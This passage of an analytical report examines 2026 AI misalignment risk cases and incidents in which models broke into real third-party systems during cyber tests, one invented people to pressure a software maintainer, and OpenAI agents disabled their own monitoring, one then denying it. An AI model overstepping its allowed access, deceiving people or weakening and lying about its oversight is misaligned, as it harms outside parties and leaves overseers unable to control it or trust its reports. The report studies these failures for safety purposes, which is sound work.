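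Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) used much the same argument in its section on sabotage. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from a new model, Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company believed it would have to speed up work on mitigations to keep the risk low.

The April assessment argued that if Mythos Preview were coherently misaligned, the tests would probably have revealed it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, criticized that argument but also said that current assessments are not critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case. If that is right, most of the support for the conclusion comes from general expectations about what such models can and will do, and a flaw in the alignment tests weakens it only slightly for now. The tests would need to be much more reliable by the time those expectations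 no longer hold.

### Three products in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) replaced this structure with a more explicit calculation. The misalignment section mainly covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. It considers eight of the pilot's pathways, leaving out the one about leaks.

Anthropic first sets aside harm through pathways not on the list and harm from misalignment that a person or another AI deliberately engineered. It argues separately that its list is good enough and that the risk from engineered misalignment is low. It then divides the remaining risk into three kinds:

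- **known misalignment**, which the company has already observed
- **unknown severe pervasive misalignment**, which would affect the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations
- **unknown severe context-dependent misalignment**, which would appear only in particular situations.

For each kind, the expected harm is roughly a product of three factors:

expected harm = P(misalignment) × harm if nothing stops it × P(nothing stops it).

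The total risk is the sum of the three products. A low factor can offset a high factor in the same product, but not one in another product. For example, strong evidence that known misalignment does little harm cannot reduce the risk from unknown pervasive misalignment.

| Kind of misalignment | Is it present? | How much harm would it do? | Would Anthropic prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Little | Likely |
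| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No reassurance claimed | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low, counting likelihood and severity together | (see left) | Likely |

On known misalignment, Anthropic concedes that its models sometimes misbehave. It describes the behaviour as concerning but not catastrophic, and attributes it to models trying too hard to complete their tasks. Low severity and good mitigation make up for this undisputed failure of alignment. The argument has two weak points. A model that quietly puts less effort into safety research is hard to detect, and when Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

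For known and context-dependent misalignment, the claim that mitigation would work rests mainly on four steps. A model that causes harm will probably make several attempts; many of them will happen where Anthropic is monitoring; the monitoring will probably catch at least one; and the company will then be able to respond. These steps cover reversible harm from use inside Anthropic. If each step had a 95% chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would hold about 81% of the time.

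The step about repeated attempts is partly a claim about the model's tendencies. The monitor will get many chances to catch a model that misbehaves carelessly, or whenever a certain kind of situation comes up, but not one that waits for a single good opportunity. The mitigation claim therefore relies on a modest form of alignment, namely that the model is not patient and strategic. This is probably why Anthropic makes a weaker mitigation claim about pervasive misalignment, which might include such patience.

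With that weaker claim, the argument depends mostly on pervasive misalignment being unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means a 1% chance and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means that Anthropic would prevent the harm 60% of the time. The chance of unmitigated harm is then 1% × 40%, or 0.4%, compared with 1% if there were no mitigation. If Anthropic had the same mitigation but no reason to think its model was aligned, the chance could be as high as 40%. If the true chance of pervasive misalignment were 10%, Anthropic would have to prevent the harm 96% of the time to keep the risk at 0.4%.

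There is also good reason to expect little from mitigation when a model is pervasively misaligned. Such a model gives its developer many opportunities to notice something wrong. If nobody has noticed, the model may well be good at hiding its misalignment, and in that case it will probably get past a monitor as it got past the tests.

Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining four arguments, each of which it rates as weaker than the conclusion:

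| Argument against unknown pervasive misalignment | Anthropic's rating of its likelihood |
|---|---|
| Earlier, similar models did not show it | Unlikely |
| Deliberate attempts to produce misaligned models gave obvious results | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training of these particular models probably did not produce it | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment did not find it | Unlikely |

These four arguments are legs in the sense used for the Sizewell B software. If "unlikely" means 10% doubt, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and the four are independent, the combined doubt is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.09%. Whether four middling arguments can combine into one this strong depends largely on the first claim in Anthropic's case.

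### What rests on the claim about covert capabilities

Claim 1 in the August report is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit the harm they do. A model with such capabilities could plan and carry out misaligned actions without leaving evidence that the company would find.

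Much of the evidence for the factors in the three products depends on Claim 1, although Claim 1 does not supply any of those factors itself. Anthropic often infers that a certain kind of misbehaviour is probably absent or rare because it has not seen any. That inference is sound only if the misbehaviour would have been visible.

| Later claim | What would happen if Claim 1 were false |
|---|---|
| Known misalignment does little harm | The company might be seeing only the careless misbehaviour and missing the deliberate kind |
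| Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Clean records from earlier models, training and the alignment assessment would mean much less |
| Expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low | The same evidence would weaken, though limits on what the models can do would still help |
| Anthropic would probably mitigate known and context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring might miss every attempt |
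| Anthropic would be somewhat likely to mitigate pervasive misalignment | An already modest claim would become weaker |
| Engineered misalignment poses little risk | A planted fault would be more likely to escape detection |

Anthropic's definition of covert capabilities includes the ability to undermine both evaluation and mitigation, so strong covert capabilities would be a shared cause of failure for the alignment and monitoring claims, as in the earlier coding agent example.

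In one of its four arguments against pervasive misalignment, the argument from earlier models, Anthropic expressly assumes that it would have noticed severe misalignment in those models. The arguments from training and from the alignment assessment need similar assumptions about the present models. If there were a 5% chance that covert capabilities would make all four arguments worthless, the combined doubt under Bloomfield and Littlewood's pessimistic rule would be about 5%, more than fifty times what it would be if the arguments were independent.

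The argument from deliberately misaligned models is the least exposed. Researchers who train a model to be misaligned know that it is, so they can check whether their tests detect it. The results are evidence about the tests themselves, much as outside testers' attacks on a monitor provide evidence about the monitor. The argument's weakness is that deliberately produced misalignment may be cruder than misalignment that arises by accident. Anthropic became less confident in this argument after a recent hacking incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

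How far the claims can offset one another depends on whether Claim 1 is true. Suppose that covert capabilities would raise the chance of pervasive misalignment, given the same clean test results, from 1% to 5%, and would raise the chance that nothing stops the harm from 40% to 90%. The product of the two chances would rise more than elevenfold, from 0.4% to 4.5%.

Better monitoring of the same kind would do little about this. Better evidence for Claim 1 would help, but it is hard to collect. In the pilot, Anthropic tested Opus 4's ability to hide things by asking it to do so, and was not highly confident that the tests had drawn out the model's full ability. A capable, misaligned model might also do badly on such tests on purpose. Anthropic lists four possibilities as limitations of the August report: covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, test awareness may be more widespread,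 models may change suddenly as they grow, and context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful or harder to find than expected.

Some safeguards depend less on Claim 1. The August report describes monitoring that reviews activity after the event, as well as security for the model's weights, isolated test environments, reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that can block an action. A properly isolated environment restricts a model even if the model can deceive a reviewer or classifier. A setup mistake can still defeat the isolation, but that mistake may be unrelated to the model's ability to deceive its evaluators.

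### From "very low" to "low"

The August report raised Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents in which models gained access to real outside systems. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence might still support "very low".

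A change of label can mean that the models have become more dangerous, that the company trusts its evidence less, or both. Here, lower trust seems to explain much of the change. Anthropic had seen behaviour that its earlier arguments implied was less likely, and had to ask what else those arguments had missed. It had not measured an increase in the rate of catastrophes.

Verbal ratings make such changes hard to interpret. In the pilot, Anthropic said that it did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. That is a fair reason for using words, but words are difficult to multiply. If "very unlikely" could mean anything from 0.1% to 5%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" could leave between 20% and 50% of the harm, the product could lie anywhere between 0.02% and 2.5%, a 125-fold difference. Laying out the factors does not make the final rating precise, but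 it still helps because a critic can see which factor matters most and challenge it directly.

### What outside reviewers could check

Anthropic writes its own risk reports and chooses which evidence to include, so the reports' value depends partly on what outsiders can check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is METR's assessment of the August argument. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented and did not change its conclusions.

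Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, presented the review as a challenge to the report's methodology. Reviewers with only the report can test this kind of argument quite well. They can check whether the three products cover every case, whether the arguments against pervasive misalignment are independent, and whether the conclusion follows from the premises as worded. But they cannot find a worrying transcript that the company overlooked or measure how often its monitor misses something. This severely limits their ability to test Claim 1, on which much else depends.

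METR had much better access when it examined a different section of the same report, on AI systems that automate research. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data as well as the private report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

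METR had been more critical of the February report's argument on the same subject. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR's reviewers said they did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. This criticism shows that METR does not automatically approve Anthropic's ratings, though it does not imply that the risk was high.

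The August report also contains a review of the misalignment argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Such a review may catch errors of logic, but it can add little to the case that Claude models are not deceiving Anthropic, since a deceptive model could also write a reassuring review.

The published reports can still be informative when they contain bad news. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that the August report left him somewhat more positive about Anthropic because the company had disclosed alarming things it did not have to reveal, provided it had not silently left out the worst. A developer's admission that its models misbehave is fairly credible, because the developer has little reason to invent it. Its statement that it found no hidden misalignment needs more support, because a poor search or a well-hidden problem would lead to the same statement.

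### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It focuses on rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's permission or control, and examines whether the agents have the means, motive and opportunity to start one.

The question about means corresponds to the inability claim, the question about motive to the alignment claim, and the question about opportunity to the monitoring claim together with limits on the agent's access. If a rogue deployment requires all three, convincing evidence that the agent lacks one of them would be enough to rule it out.

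Covert capabilities fit best under means, but they also affect the answers about motive and opportunity. An agent that can hide its intentions makes evidence about motive less reliable, and one that can hide its actions has more opportunities than its developer thinks. The scheme therefore has the same weakness as Anthropic's. Its advantage is that someone other than the developer answers the questions and can ask the same ones about four companies. If one company's agents seemed as capable as the others' but the company monitored less of their work, the comparison would show a difference that a single company's report might not.

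METR (2026) later said that broad analysis and deep access had let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than reports on one model at release. Misalignment can do harm before a model is released, or even if it never is. Anthropic was already using Model 2 internally and did not plan to release it.

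Periodic assessments go out of date quickly. METR's assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. In April, Anthropic rated Mythos Preview as riskier than its earlier models, and by July it was assessing Mythos 5 and Model 2.

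## Incidents in which more than one safeguard failed

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed incidents in which several safeguards were missing or ineffective at once. These incidents are the closest thing to field evidence on whether one safeguard makes up for weakness in another.

Safeguards can fail together in three ways. The failures can be a coincidence, with unrelated causes, as when a smoke alarm has a flat battery on the night a pan catches fire. They can have a common cause, as when a power cut stops both the alarm and the sprinkler pump. Or one failure can cause the other, called a knock-on failure, as when the fire burns through the alarm's cable.

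### Anthropic's four cases

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. One outside partner had built all the tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

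- **Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test environment shut it down, went looking for it, and broke into an unrelated party's system.
- **Opus 4.7** mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, then copied and altered its user records. It did this in four separate runs.
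- **An early version of Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times in all to give up, but a fault in the test software prevented it, and it broke into a third party's machine.

Few safeguards were in place. Anthropic had switched off its cyber classifiers, the programs that block hacking in its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. The prompts did not say which systems were off limits. Monitoring was usually an automated review of a sample of transcripts afterwards. The remaining safeguards were the isolation of the test environment and the model's own alignment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", namely the configuration of the environment.

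Alignment should have been the backup, since a well-aligned model would have stopped when it saw signs that its surroundings were real. Mythos 5 saw many such signs and explained them away. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies classified 79% of them as evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion at only 1% of its actions.

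Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 settled on its plan, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the system was live did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

The other models handled the evidence differently. The research model ran experiments, wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the internet, and stopped when it recognized a real company's name. That may have been luck, because it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. A notice denying permission reduced the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 touched the company's site from about 69% to 23%. A firmer notice reduced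 it to zero.

When Anthropic first disclosed three of the cases in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It later said that it should not have relied on those statements. By the end of August it had found one operational failure and two alignment failures: biased reasoning about the evidence, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

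### Coincidences and knock-on failures in the tests

The Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 cases are best classed as coincidences, because the misconfiguration was a mistake in an outside partner's environment, while the models' tendencies came from training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chose the one trained without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now thinks this choice was a mistake and probably made the model less aligned, but the choice was unrelated to the network settings. The false statement about internet access may have encouraged Mythos 5 to believe it was in a simulation, but the replays suggest this statement was not the main cause.

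A second safeguard adds little protection if it usually fails, even if it fails independently of the first. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. If one test environment in 100 were open by mistake, and the model misbehaved at that rate in every environment, harm would follow in 0.82% of tests. Alignment would then remove less than a fifth of the risk. With Sonnet 5, which took such actions in 12% of runs, harm would follow in only 0.12% of tests. The real rates are probably lower, because another AI system was trying to provoke misbehaviour in the simulation.

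The other two cases look more like knock-on failures, in which an operational fault helped to produce the misbehaviour. Both models had lost their targets and had no working way to give up. When Anthropic replayed the research model's case with a command for abandoning a broken task, the model used it every time within four turns of finding its target gone. No such experiment exists for the Opus 4.6 case, but the model's repeated attempts to stop suggest that the lack of a way to give up contributed there too. Both models still failed as a backup safeguard, because they could have left strangers' computers alone without a special command.

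### Whether a monitor would have helped

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the records of the three cases it had studied in depth. Its offline monitor, which reviews activity after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated and therefore harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

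This is a common cause that would be easy to overlook in a safety case. The same biased reasoning that led the model to do harm would have disabled the monitor meant to catch it, without the model planning to deceive anyone. A low miss rate on models that describe their harmful acts accurately would not have revealed the problem. In the research model's case, the monitor would have raised an alarm, but probably only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it.

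Other monitors did better. The cyber classifiers would have blocked all three cases, as would a new monitor that stops a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier that checks actions in Anthropic's coding product would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects the activity looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier has instructions to allow.

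### The UK test of Mythos 5

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models attempted similar exercises on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and took actions against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that such actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%.

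In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Internet access was deliberate here, because AISI wanted to know what the models could do under the conditions a skilled human attacker would have.

| Safeguard | Anthropic's four cases | UK test |
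|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Failed by accident | Left out on purpose |
| Classifiers that block hacking | Switched off for testing | Switched off for testing |
| Explicit limits in the prompt | Missing | No rule against using the internet or deceiving people |
| Monitoring able to stop a run | Generally missing | Missing |
| The model's alignment | Failed | Failed in ten of 122 runs |

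The safeguards in the UK incident failed for a common reason, a mistaken assumption about how the models would behave. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It did not expect an agent to act against real people, and it had not seen a clear need to forbid such behaviour in models with alignment training. In effect, the testers relied on presumed alignment to make up for weak containment. When that presumption proved wrong, little else in the test could stop the agent.

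The safeguards that worked did not depend on that assumption. AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then the unsanctioned activity had continued intermittently for up to three days. The project's maintainer had no reason to trust the agent, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

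A later investigation also casts doubt on using a model's answers to questions as evidence that it is aligned. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they compared showed some gap between what they said and what they did, although its size depended on the wording of the question. A developer who judged these models by their answers would have overestimated how well they would behave during a long task.

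AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Under that rule, good alignment results can no longer justify weak containment.

### OpenAI's agents and their monitors

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened the systems that monitored them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents treated routine instructions as permission to do so, and that one later denied having done it. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Radar Digital's *OpenAI agents disable internal safety mechanisms* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that both cases arose in internal coding tasks and that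 OpenAI did not rank them among its most severe cases.

These are the year's clearest cases of one safeguard's failure causing another's. The monitors failed because the agents' misbehaviour had weakened them, not because they broke down independently or missed something difficult.

A monitor's miss rate in tests does not include the chance that an agent disables the monitor. Suppose that an agent has a 10% chance of being misaligned and that a working monitor misses 5% of a misaligned agent's harmful acts. The risk of an undetected harmful act is then 0.5%. If a misaligned agent also has a 30% chance of first disabling the monitor unnoticed, the real miss rate is 30% + 70% × 5%, or 33.5%, and the risk is about 3.4%. A more accurate monitor could not bring the risk below 3%, but denying the agent any means of changing the monitor could.

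The agents may not have been hostile. If OpenAI's benign explanation is right, an agent can remove a safeguard just because it obstructs a task, and the company's evidence that the agent has no harmful goals would be correct but wouldn't show that the agent will leave safeguards in place. The false denial is a separate problem, because a company can't find out by asking the agent whether the monitor is intact.

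### Missing counts

The incidents are few and not independent of one another. All of Anthropic's cases involved one partner's tests, and four of the seven runs attacked the same company. In the UK test, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Nine runs out of 43 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave.

These are also only the incidents that somebody detected. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a further set that contained the Opus 4.6 case from January. Staff found that set in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.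 Claude might share some of the offline monitor's tendency to accept convincing excuses, although it did find the Mythos 5 case again.

Nearly all the evidence comes from tests with safeguards off. Anthropic's classifiers would have stopped its three main cases early, so the same combination of failures is much less likely in its released products. But those classifiers react to hacking, so they may not stop cases like OpenAI's, which arose in ordinary coding work. Anthropic's cases also provide little evidence about the covert capabilities that its August risk report weighs so heavily, because Anthropic did not find that the models tried to conceal what they had done.

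Nobody has counted how often AI safeguards in use fail separately and together, as Knight and Leveson did for their programs, though these counts are the most relevant to offsets. The public would have heard of four incidents if isolation had failed 100 times and the models had behaved well on 96 of those occasions, which would make alignment a good backup. It would also have heard of four if isolation had failed five times and the models had behaved well once, which would make alignment a poor backup. Anthropic found other misconfigurations in its internal tests that models had used without compromising any outside system, but it did not say how many.
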